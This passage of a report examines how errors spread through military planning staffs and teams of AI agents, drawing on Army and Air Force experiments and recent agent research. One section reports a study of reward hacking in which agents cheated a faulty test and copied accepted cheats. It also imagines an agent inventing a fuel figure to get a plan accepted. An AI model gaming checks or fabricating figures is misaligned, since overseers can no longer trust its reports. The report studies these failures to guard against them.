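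The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) covers four recent exercises for large headquarters. Staffs concentrated on maneuver and artillery and assumed that the supply and protection planners would adapt to the finished plan. They also didn't sufficiently develop their branch plans, which prepare for foreseeable changes in the situation. The U.S. Army's *Planning* criticizes staffs for jumping straight to courses of action, although FM 5-0 proposes spending 30% of the available time on mission analysis.

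Given these accounts, the old problems have probably not disappeared, but the accounts don't establish whether 30% or 70% of plans are now unsatisfactory.

### The CADET experiment

In 2000 the Army tested a planning program against officers working by hand. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the test, which involved eight majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service. The officers sketched a brigade course of action on a computer and described it in structured sentences. A program called CADET then worked out the detailed tasks, assigned them to units, predicted enemy reactions and estimated losses and supplies. CADET used conventional AI planning and scheduling, not a language model.

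After four hours of training, the officers split into two groups of four. One group planned with the software and the other by hand. The next day they swapped methods and planned for a similar scenario. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a synchronization matrix for the best one.

The officers using CADET edited only 10–15% of the entries in its matrix. The finished plans compared favorably with the manual ones and had roughly equal estimates of losses and mission time. The software could save several hours on the war game. Rasch and colleagues say the test was too small for statistical conclusions, but they cite a separate experiment on CADET, with more cases and several independent judges, that supported the finding on quality.

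The 10–15% reflects what the officers changed, so it may differ from the error rate. An officer may change a correct entry out of preference, or leave a wrong one because it looks plausible. The second is a particular concern here because the officers had trouble understanding the software's matrix. It was unusually large and detailed, and someone else's reasoning is hard to follow in that format. They may have left some entries alone because they could not easily check them.

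CADET also had a simpler job than an agent that plans from the division's order. The officers devised the course of action, and the program filled in the details. The experiment is good evidence that software can fill in those details about as well as a staff, but it does not cover mission analysis.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most recent comparisons in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Their decisions take minutes, so the experiments resemble the faster targeting sequence more than the MDMP.

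In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, battle managers had to work out what actions were possible and permissible against a given object on the battlefield. They worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with software that developers had just written. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions and that its errors were "on par with human error". If that means the same share of answers were wrong, the software also produced about three times as many wrong answers. Because the unaided run always came first, some of the improvement in the teams' speed may come from practice.

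The second experiment matched weapons to targets. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that machine accuracy was again on par with human accuracy. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two vendors each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be unusable, and at 90%, 600 would be. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the machine plans were not viable and that the errors were subtle, which makes it harder to sort through so many options. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

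The figures of 97% viability for the best software and 48% for people come from the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven development teams took part, but the release doesn't give an average for the machines or the number of plans the judges scored. Choosing the best of seven inflates the result somewhat, but not enough to explain the 49-point gap. For example, if all seven had a true rate of 85% and the judges scored 30 plans from each, luck would raise the top score to about 93% on average.

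The test was simpler than real operations in at least one respect, because the simulation could not fully include weather and people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A lieutenant who took part described some of the machine outputs as "about 80% solutions", meaning a good starting point that still needed work. Evidently, a plan can count as viable without being ready to execute.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions for the first time, so that one program's list of possible actions fed the choice of weapon, which fed the course of action. This is the closest any of these experiments has come to testing how errors compound. If each function were right 90% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, the chain would be right 73% of the time. But *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) reports gains in speed and no error rates.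 One captain's team took 50 minutes to an hour to do a task by hand and completed five or six in the same time with the software. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the data analysis was still under way in July.

Another DASH event that month compared baseline runs with runs using vendors' tools, and software measured each trial in real time. The public account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again omits viability and error figures. The Air Force therefore probably has better data on this question than it has made public.

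### Estimating human error step by step

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate human error when they cannot observe enough complete operations. It breaks a job into small steps, assigns each step an error probability, and adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for US nuclear power plants. Many of its numbers rest on expert judgment, and none come from military staffs.

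Suppose an engineer officer copies 40 items (times, places and unit names) from the brigade's synchronization matrix into the engineer annex. The handbook's nominal rate for writing an item incorrectly is 0.003, so the chance of at least one copying error is 1 − 0.997⁴⁰, or about 11%. For skilled people doing step-by-step work under a heavy workload, the handbook doubles the rate, which raises the chance to 21%.

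A second officer now checks the annex against the matrix. The handbook estimates that a routine check using written material has a 10% chance of missing an error. But the two officers may share an assumption, or the checker may trust a careful colleague and read quickly. THERP therefore raises the checker's chance of failure, N, according to how strongly that failure depends on the first officer's mistake.

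| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses an error | With N = 10% | Chance that the annex still has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1.2% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 2.7% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 6.4% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 11.3% |

The last column assumes the normal workload. The higher dependence levels may be too pessimistic for an ordinary check, since the 10% miss rate probably already allows for some misplaced trust. But dependence still matters much more than modest differences in the checker's skill. A checker who would miss 20% of errors when working independently catches more than one who would miss 10% independently but has high dependence on the writer.

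These rates apply to copying and checking, which are similar in a control room and a headquarters, but not to judgments such as whether a road can carry tanks. The officers in the division experiment overlooked 78% of the relevant facts, 260 times the handbook's rate for a slip in writing. An analysis that counted only copying and checking errors would greatly overstate a staff's reliability.

### How human and agent errors differ

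People perform worse when they are tired or rushed. In an experiment that Fallesen summarizes, lieutenant colonels with unlimited time consulted more sources and planned better than those with 45 minutes. In a chapter for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Captain Preston Robinson found that company commanders who made rest a priority performed better at the National Training Center, although this may be because well-organized commanders find more time to sleep. Agents do not get tired, but their accuracy can fall as the text they work from grows, so by the third day of an operation their performance may decline much as a tired person's does.

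The warning signs differ, however. A rushed staff tends to leave visible gaps, like the missing enemy reactions in those 9 courses of action. An agent usually fills every cell of a matrix in the same confident style, whether or not it has the information it needs. A commander who has learned to look for thin or unfinished work could easily miss an agent's errors.

People also lose information that an agent could save to a file. After one battalion exercise, staff members remembered only 63% of the important information colleagues had given them. In another, planners changed topic about every five minutes and worked on just one of twelve goals without interruption. An agent should have an advantage if it looks up the saved information when needed.

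Human staffs also benefit from variety in their errors, because a checker can catch mistakes that the first person missed. If an officer makes three errors per thousand entries and a checker with low dependence reviews the work, about four errors remain in 10,000 entries. If an agent makes only one error per thousand and is checked by a copy of the same model that shares all its blind spots, ten remain in 10,000. The agent's finished product is worse even though the agent makes a third as many errors as the officer. Complete dependence is an extreme assumption, but assuming zero dependence between two copies of one model would also be unjustified.

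Staff members can also question each other, although they do this less well than one might expect. Fallesen cites an observer who watched a commander learn that a corps would run out of tank ammunition in a day and a half. The commander asked which units would run out and whether others could spare some, but no one could answer. In another exercise, a corps commander sometimes challenged the staff's assumptions, but typically nobody followed up. When intelligence students predicted where an enemy would attack, they gave too little weight to later evidence against their first guess and sometimes dismissed it as deception. Agents in failed runs also tend to carry on despite contrary evidence, but human colleagues are at least likely to start from different first guesses.

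### What a fair comparison would require

A comparison between people and agents is fair when both produce the same thing from the same information and the same judges score both. CADET and the third DASH experiment come reasonably close to this for narrow tasks. The staff college's trial used a common scenario but measured how closely the agents' briefing resembled the students', so it could not have shown the agents doing better than the students. It would be unfair to compare an agent's unreviewed draft with a human order that has been through several reviews, or to compare the 64% rate of unsatisfactory plans with a benchmark score.

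A matched trial for the river crossing would give the same division order to human staffs, to agents working alone, and to staffs using agents. All would have 14 hours and the same chance to ask the division questions. Each staff would work with agents on some scenarios and without them on others, and half the staffs would start with agents, as in the CADET test. Judges would score the finished orders in a common format without knowing who wrote them. Every order would need several judges, since even MA-Bench's experienced planners often disagreed.

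Scoring whole plans as satisfactory or not would take too much staff time. To distinguish a 64% failure rate from a 50% one reliably, researchers would need about 190 plans from each group. At 128 staff-hours per plan, the human group alone would take more than 24,000 hours. Scoring ten critical judgments in each plan is more practical. If errors were independent, about 200 judgments per group, from 20 plans, would be enough to distinguish a 20% error rate from a 10% one. If errors cluster, researchers would need somewhat more judgments.

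The researchers should also plant a few known errors, such as the wrong mark on the road, and record which later products contain them and who notices. That would measure how often each group recovers from an error as well as how often it makes one. Some of the human staffs should plan after two days with little sleep, because that is when a brigade is likely to need help.

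## What happens downstream when the intelligence estimate is wrong?

A wrong intelligence estimate usually spreads to most of the plan, because many planning documents use it and few of them repeat the doubts behind it. Researchers have measured this spread by planting errors in chains of agents, though the agents were solving mathematics problems or writing company reports. In one experiment, three of four models lost 63–77% of their accuracy when the first agent passed on a wrong figure. They recovered much of that accuracy when later agents could read the original problem.

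### One wrong location, followed through the plan

Suppose the brigade's map is right this time, but its intelligence estimate is wrong about which side of the river the enemy's tank company is on. A villager has reported armored vehicles crossing east on a ferry, but nobody has confirmed the report. The intelligence section writes that the company has possibly withdrawn to a wood on the far bank, four hours from either crossing site. In fact, it is still on the near bank, an hour's drive from the brigade's bridging equipment.

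| Product | What the staff puts in it | Result when the tanks attack from the near bank |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy situation template (a map of expected enemy positions) | Tank company in the eastern wood | The near bank looks empty |
| Courses of action | Most antitank missiles cross with the first infantry | Only a small guard protects the engineers |
| War game | Tanks arrive from the east at 0400 | Nobody has rehearsed an attack on the bridge from the west |
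| Decision points | Commit the reserve when the tanks leave the eastern wood | The signal never comes |
| Collection plan | Drones watch the eastern wood and its roads | No sensor covers the tanks |
| Fire support plan | Artillery prepares targets on the eastern roads | The guns have no prepared targets near the bridge |

Switching from the northern site to the southern one would not help, because both courses of action contain the same error.

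### Fan-out

The table shows fan-out, in which one input feeds many products. In the brigade's 14-hour timetable, the staff uses the estimate directly in the restated mission, the courses of action and the war game, and five more products depend on those three. If all eight inherit the estimate's errors, a 1% chance of a wrong estimate produces as many faulty products on average as a separate 1% chance of error in each of the eight. Halving the estimate's error rate would then prevent as many faulty products on average as halving the separate error rates of all eight.

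Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how factual errors affect teams of AI agents answering questions that require facts from several documents. They used six kinds of team and three Qwen models. An error in the input that the whole team shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the other agents still had the correct version. Dividing a plan among more agents therefore gives little protection against a wrong estimate if they all start from it.

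How much accuracy fell also depended on the team's structure. With the oldest of the three models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

### How "possible" becomes fact

The wording of the estimate in the example made its weakness clear, but a synchronization matrix has no obvious place for the word "possibly". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that agents lose uncertainty at hand-offs because they pass on only the decision. A firm identification and a near-tie between two locations can end up as the same symbol on the map. Models sometimes drop the uncertainty earlier, by presenting unconfirmed reports as fact in the mission analysis.

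The loss matters more when judgments depend on one another. Suppose the intelligence section is 70% sure that the tanks crossed the river, 80% sure that they went to the eastern wood if they did, and 80% sure that tanks in that wood would need four hours. Each judgment is likely on its own, but the chance that all three are right is only 45%. The war game has the tanks arriving at 0400 without accounting for that uncertainty.

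The US Senate Intelligence Committee found the same fault in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and called it "layering". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the committee's 2004 report described assessments built on earlier work "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". The committee limited this criticism to "a few significant instances", as quoted by OnTheIssues. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, conceded in PBS's *intelligence failures background report* that the estimate's opening summary lacked sufficient caveats, while the full text explained the uncertainties and dissents much better. Apparently some readers did not reach the full text, and an agent that drafts an annex from a summary of the estimate is in the same position.

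Language models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they reword them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models raised a sentence's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Radiology is the closer match to intelligence work, because radiologists also describe particular cases in carefully graded terms. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% sounded more certain than the original, and after five successive paraphrases 40% did. The figure would have reached 67% if each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, so the effect accumulated more slowly than that.

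These rates are probably higher than a staff would see. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained hedges, and when models reworked whole reports, only 2–5% of the sentences changed in certainty. But a long estimate could still contain a few such changes, and a single change to what it says about the tanks is enough to affect the plan.

### Why collection may not correct the error

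The staff also uses the estimate to decide where to look. Suppose "possibly" means a 70% chance that the company is on the far bank and a 30% chance that it is on the near bank. A drone searches the far bank, where it would find the company 60% of the time if it were there, and sees nothing. The chance that the tanks are on the far bank should now fall to

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 48%

This is a good reason to search the near bank next. But if rewriting has turned 70% into 99%, the same empty search lowers the figure only to about 98%, and the staff will probably conclude that the tanks are well camouflaged and send the next drone to the far bank too.

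Analysts of Iraq's weapons reacted to missing evidence in much the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Senate committee found that they assumed sources who denied the weapons programs were lying or uninformed. They kept their assumptions even when UN inspectors searched the country for months without finding banned stocks.

An agent that chooses its own sources could make this worse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a shared picture for a group of ships and queries whichever sensors would best fill the gaps it finds. If such an agent had stored the location of the brigade's enemy as known, it would find no gap on the near bank and query no sensors there. Richard and colleagues inferred this kind of risk from how agents work and did not test it.

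### Korea, autumn 1950

In November 1950, American commanders in Korea launched an offensive based on an estimate that greatly understated the number of Chinese troops they faced. United Nations forces had broken the North Korean army and were advancing toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. In October the CIA judged full-scale Chinese intervention unlikely that year, and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, told President Truman much the same. Within days, Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu in large numbers. They marched at night and hid during the day, so air reconnaissance detected few of them. In late November, MacArthur's headquarters put their strength at no more than about 70,000, when it was roughly 300,000.

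The plan depended on the lower figure. MacArthur sent two forces north with wide mountains between them, which was a tolerable risk only if few Chinese troops were there to exploit the gap. The offensive began on November 24, and the Chinese attacked the next night. By January the UN forces had retreated south of Seoul.

Korea is a less clear-cut example of a plan inheriting an error than the river crossing, because UN units had already fought Chinese troops and taken prisoners, which gave commanders evidence against the estimate. Historians have also argued that MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, fitted the numbers to what MacArthur wanted to do, so the plan may have influenced the estimate as well as the other way round. An agent that updates an estimate with the approved plan in its context could have a similar bias, since models tend to repeat errors already in their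 context.

### Errors planted in chains of agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked wrong figures through a chain of four agents that turned company filings into a report. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced the text, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher's figures before the analyst saw them. GPT-4o, working without the filings, caught 72% of the errors in the researcher's notes but only 51% in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop to errors changing form, as when a wrong cost becomes a wrong growth rate and then a sentence about rising costs. Part of the drop may simply be due to wrong figures being left out of the final report, so that GPT-4o could not flag them there. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain on a different model without any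 checks, 39% of the wrong figures were missing from the final report.

Checking at every hand-off cut the share of wrong figures that survived from 61% to 16%, and the check after the first agent accounted for most of that reduction. A single check at the end lowered it only to 58%. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking, but their final check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The checking program also had the correct values to compare against, which an intelligence section does not have.

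*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the largest losses. Four agents in sequence extracted the facts from a mathematics problem, set it up, calculated the answer and formatted it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. When the first output contained a false value, three of the four models tested kept only 23–37% of their error-free accuracy. When the later agents could also read the original problem, those models kept about 70%. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, was so weak at the task that the error made no measurable difference.

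Showing the next agent the problem gave almost the whole benefit. Passing along the full history of earlier outputs did not help, because that history contained the error. Most of the benefit disappeared in a control test that replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so it came mainly from the problem's content rather than the extra text. All four models were fairly small open models with their reasoning modes switched off, and stronger models may recover more often on their own.

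Access to the original problem could also explain a result that seems to point the other way. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted errors in a single small model's solutions and found that early errors did less damage than late ones. A wrong number in the second step reduced accuracy by 15%, compared with 52% for one in the last step. The model still had access to the problem, so it could work around an early mistake, whereas agents in a strict chain could not.

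Visible errors did much less harm than hidden ones in Chen, Gu and colleagues' *OrchestraBench* (2026). In a chain of arithmetic steps, Claude recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculation itself. Three kinds of hidden error, including false information in the shared context, spread to all the later steps in chains of up to seven steps, and retrying reproduced them. The researchers acknowledge that this spread is partly built into the test, since a wrong sum makes every later sum wrong. In a military plan, many products can tolerate a small error in the intelligence estimate.

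Anyone who repeats these experiments with staff products will have to distinguish an agent that repeats a planted error from one that reports it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a travel-planning test in which an automated judge failed to do so and marked agents as hallucinating when they pointed out a teammate's mistake.

### Keeping doubts and corrections attached to the plan

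The simplest remedy is to store a confidence level and a source with every fact. For the tanks, the entry might read: "Eastern wood; possible; one villager's report of vehicles on a ferry, unconfirmed." Asking a model to preserve the uncertainty is not enough. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing and leave the certainty unchanged, the share of altered scientific paraphrases fell only from 51% to 40%. A program that copies the confidence level from one product to the next would avoid the rewording.

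A percentage alone would leave out why the staff is unsure and what could settle the question. Shi and colleagues propose passing part of the model's internal state to the next agent, which preserved more information in a small test than a score or a written explanation did. But officers could not read that internal state, and many commercial models do not give customers access to it. The estimate's source is more useful to a staff, because an officer who sees that the estimate depends on one villager knows whom to question.

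Later agents should also be able to read the original reports, though not every agent needs every document. Yu and colleagues gave evidence to one well-chosen agent per team. On two of their three models, accuracy was close to or above what it was when every agent received the evidence, at 55–60% of the cost. In the river crossing, the villager's report could restore the doubt about the tanks, but the staff would still have to look for them to learn where they are.

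Marking the location as an assumption helps because staffs are supposed to confirm their assumptions or plan for being wrong. The collection plan would then include the near bank. A single drone flight there, with a 60% chance of detection, would probably find the company, while repeated flights over the far bank never would. The commander might also keep some antitank missiles beside the bridge until the search was complete.

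If a patrol does find the tanks, the staff has to redo everything that depends on their location. A record of which products use which facts would let it keep the rest, such as the terrain map and the list of tasks. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing teams of agents, similarly points out that a failed run can contain useful work alongside the affected chain. In the brigade's timetable, the work that follows the estimate takes 8.5 hours. If the patrol reports at hour 9, a human staff repeating all of that work would finish at hour 17.5, three and a half hours after its deadline. Agents could redo the drafts much faster, which may be one of their main advantages over a human staff.

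The corrected location then has to replace every copy of the wrong one. Richard and colleagues report that current systems have trouble doing this once information has spread among several agents and sessions, and that old and new versions can exist side by side. In 87 of the 266 cases in which Singh and Pawar's program caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent still did not use the correct one. A fire support plan corrected in this way would no longer include targets in the eastern wood, but it would still have none on the near bank.

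## How do errors pass between headquarters that plan at the same time?

An error in a division's plan can reach every headquarters below it, because each one takes its mission from the order of the headquarters above it. When they all plan at the same time, they finish sooner but work from drafts that the division may still correct. Subordinate staffs can also catch the division's mistakes, but they are less likely to if they all use the same model to read its order.

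### Nested and parallel planning

A division order gives each brigade a task and a purpose, which the brigade turns into its restated mission. The brigade order then does the same for its battalions. This nesting keeps the plans consistent, but it also passes on mistakes, because subordinate planners by convention treat the higher commander's assumptions as facts. If the division assumes enemy tanks need four hours to reach the river, its brigades and battalions will plan on four hours too.

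If k echelons plan one after another and each uses the usual third of the time it has, (2/3)ᵏ of the original time remains. That is 67% after the division, 44% after the brigades and 30% after the battalions. Suppose the division receives its order 63 hours before the infantry cross the river. It plans for 21 hours, the brigades for 14 and the battalions for a little over nine. The battalions issue their orders at hour 44, which leaves 19 hours for everyone below them. The smallest units often get much less. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) describes lieutenants and sergeants who have one to two hours to plan after receiving a fragmentary order.

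Parallel planning recovers much of this time because the brigades start work from the division's warning orders instead of waiting for its finished order. Suppose the second warning order, which follows mission analysis, goes out at hour 7, the brigades warn their battalions at hour 12, and each level finishes three hours after the level above. The battalion orders are then ready at hour 27, which is 17 hours sooner than with sequential planning.

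U.S. Army trainers recommend combining the second and third warning orders during fast-moving operations. Subordinates then receive one fuller draft instead of two, although they presumably start detailed planning later.

### One division, four brigades and sixteen battalions

Suppose the division's map, rather than the brigade's, wrongly marks the road as impassable for tanks. The division has four brigades with four battalions each, so the error will pass to 20 subordinate plans if nobody corrects it. The table shows how many plans, including the division's own, are already under way or finished when the correction arrives.

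| Correction arrives | Echelons plan one after another | Echelons plan in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hour 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Hour 18 | 1 | 21 |
| Hour 30 | 5 | 21 |
| Hour 40 | 21 | 21 |

The correction probably requires revisions to 11 of the 21 plans. The division must revise its own plan, and the brigade that crosses the river, the brigade that passes through it, and their eight battalions must rework their timetables. The other two brigades are guarding a flank and waiting in reserve, so they can probably keep their plans, but their staffs and those of their eight battalions still have to check whether the correction affects them.

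Parallel planning usually saves time even when a plan has to be corrected. If a correction at hour 18 delays everything by eight hours, the battalion orders come out at hour 35, nine hours earlier than if the echelons had planned in turn without a correction. The greater danger is that the correction does not reach every copy of the plan. If each of the ten subordinate headquarters that must revise has a 95% chance of replacing the old timing throughout its plan, there is a 40% chance that at least one will leave it in somewhere. One battalion might then expect the tanks at 0400 while its neighbors expect them at 0230.

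### When every echelon uses the same model

Passing a plan to different people can expose its mistakes. U.S. Army trainers see this inside a division headquarters, where a team that receives a plan asks questions and notices problems that the planners missed after days of work. Brigades and battalions can also find problems in the division's order, though reviewing it is not their main job.

Suppose a brigade has a 40% chance of missing the mistake about the road. If four brigades read the order independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. But if all four use the same model, they may share a blind spot. This is a common-cause error, meaning the same error in several places because they share a source. In a simple version of the calculation, a fraction f of each reader's misses comes from a blind spot that all readers share, and the rest are independent. With k readers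 who each miss the mistake with probability m, the chance that all of them miss it is

fm + (1 − fm) × [(1 − f)m / (1 − fm)]ᵏ

| Share of misses in common (f) | One brigade | Four brigades | Four brigades and 16 battalions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 40% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If half the misses are shared, adding 16 battalions to the four brigades makes almost no difference. The shared fraction, f, is unknown for staff products. It is probably high when the model that reads the order also helped write it, because the model has already missed the errors that remain. A test with errors planted by people could therefore make the model look like a better reviewer than it would be in practice. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in evaluation, where the signals used to train and test agents may rest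 on the same assumptions.

A shared model also makes it more likely that several brigades fail together. Suppose each of four brigades has a 5% chance of misjudging the enemy. On average, 0.2 of the four plans are wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. But all four are wrong about once in 160,000 operations if the errors are independent, and once in 20 if they always coincide. A division can use its reserve to help one brigade with a bad plan, but it has no remedy if all four plans are wrong.

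Different models at different echelons would lower f, but not to zero if every headquarters still draws its roads from the same terrain database.

### How the structure of a team affects its errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison of agent teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models and six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The second column of the table gives a rough military equivalent for each structure.

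| Structure | Rough military equivalent | Average success, all six benchmarks | Financial analysis | Crafting items in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One staff writes every plan | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Independent | Brigades plan alone and the division joins the results together | 37% | 55% | 17% |
| Decentralized | Brigades exchange drafts until they agree | 48% | 61% | 33% |
| Centralized | The division assigns the work and checks it | 46% | 63% | 28% |
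| Hybrid | The division checks and brigades also exchange drafts | 45% | 60% | 35% |

Teams did much better on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. They did much worse in Minecraft, where each crafting step depends on the one before and messages between agents used up a limited token budget. Planning across a division involves both kinds of work. Four brigades with separate sectors can plan largely independently, but within each brigade the war game has to wait for the courses of action. This suggests giving separate agents to separate brigades and being more cautious about splitting one brigade's chain of reasoning among several agents. A headquarters would probably allow its agents far more than the study's average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so its losses on sequential work might be smaller.

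The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These numbers estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more likely a team is to fail. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes them alongside a proof that n independent agents can raise the probability of failure by at most a factor of n. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used no more than four agents, so by that proof 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure probabilities. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralized ones.

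A central checker still helped with some kinds of error. Agents working alone failed to use an established fact 16–25% of the time, compared with 8% in centralized teams. The hybrid structure most resembles a real division, where orders come from above and neighboring units coordinate directly. It had the highest rate of coordination failures such as misread messages (12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams).

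Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. A division that uses different models to get independent reviews may therefore lose accuracy. The value of those reviews depends on whether different models make different mistakes, which the experiment did not measure.

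A central headquarters can also spread errors quickly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in agent teams much as epidemiologists model infections, and its authors found that errors saturated teams with a hub quickly and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since a hub that checks its subordinates' work can stop their errors but also passes its own to everyone. In the model, errors grow at first when

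βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an error passes along one link in a round of messages, δ is the chance that an agent corrects it, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the network, a measure of how densely it is connected. For the division's command tree, with messages passing up and down, ρ(A) is about 2.8. If all 21 headquarters exchanged drafts with one another, it would be 20. With a 10% chance of correction per round, errors would grow if β exceeded 3.5% in the tree or 0.5% in the full exchange. If messages only went down the tree, ρ(A) would be zero. The division's error would still reach the battalions, but the battalions could not send it back up to spread again.

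### Why agent teams fail

Many team failures begin when instructions are unclear or an agent doesn't ask for clarification. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of runs from seven agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faulty specifications, misalignment between agents and weak verification. Misalignment includes cases in which an agent proceeds on a wrong assumption instead of asking a teammate. A brigade agent could likewise guess at the meaning of an ambiguous division order, and its battalions would then plan as if the guess were fact.

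The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. These failures are apparently easier to recognize than faults in a mission analysis, on which MA-Bench's planners reached a kappa of only 0.43. Cemri and colleagues also redesigned some of the teams and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. The models were older than today's, and better ones may misunderstand each other less.

It is harder to tell which repair would prevent the most failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes interact, and its taxonomy comes only from runs that ended in a wrong answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views, so more discussion is not always the remedy. In the division,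 the correct minority view might come from the one battalion whose scouts have driven on the road.

### When agents copy a bad example

Agents can also pick up bad practices from work they see in a shared file. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault, or they could violate their instructions and cheat by writing code that passed anyway.

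Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance.

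Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate at 12% after three rounds, instead of the 30% it would otherwise have reached. In small teams, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

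Planning software could create a similar incentive. Suppose the division's system rejects any plan without a fuel figure, and one brigade's agent invents a figure to get its plan accepted. The other brigades' agents could find the accepted plan in a shared folder and do the same. If the division later rejects the plan but leaves it in the folder, some agents may still copy it, so the division should remove it and tell the other brigades what was wrong.

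These rates probably overstate how readily an honest mistake would spread, because the cheat let agents pass a test they could not otherwise pass, and a wrong mark on a map offers no such reward. The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. If a division uses one model everywhere, almost none of its agents may copy a bad example, or almost all of them may.

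### The case for planning with many agents

Two Finnish officers, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), argue in *Beyond Linear Planning* that keeping the existing process is the greater risk. They write that step-by-step staff work oversimplifies war and keeps planners stuck on familiar ideas. They propose six-member planning teams in which AI fills two or three of the places, takes on different roles and continually generates enemy courses of action, including improbable ones. At the river, one agent's job might be to find a way for the tanks to arrive early, which could lead someone to question whether the road is really closed.

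Liikola and Blomvall's main historical case is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when soldiers without insignia took the parliament building and outsiders struggled to recognize that this was a military operation. They think a team of agents might have helped defenders identify it sooner, though perhaps not prevent it. They also cite a study of emergency response in which teams that included AI had better shared awareness of the situation than all-human teams, even though members of the teams with AI felt they understood each other less.

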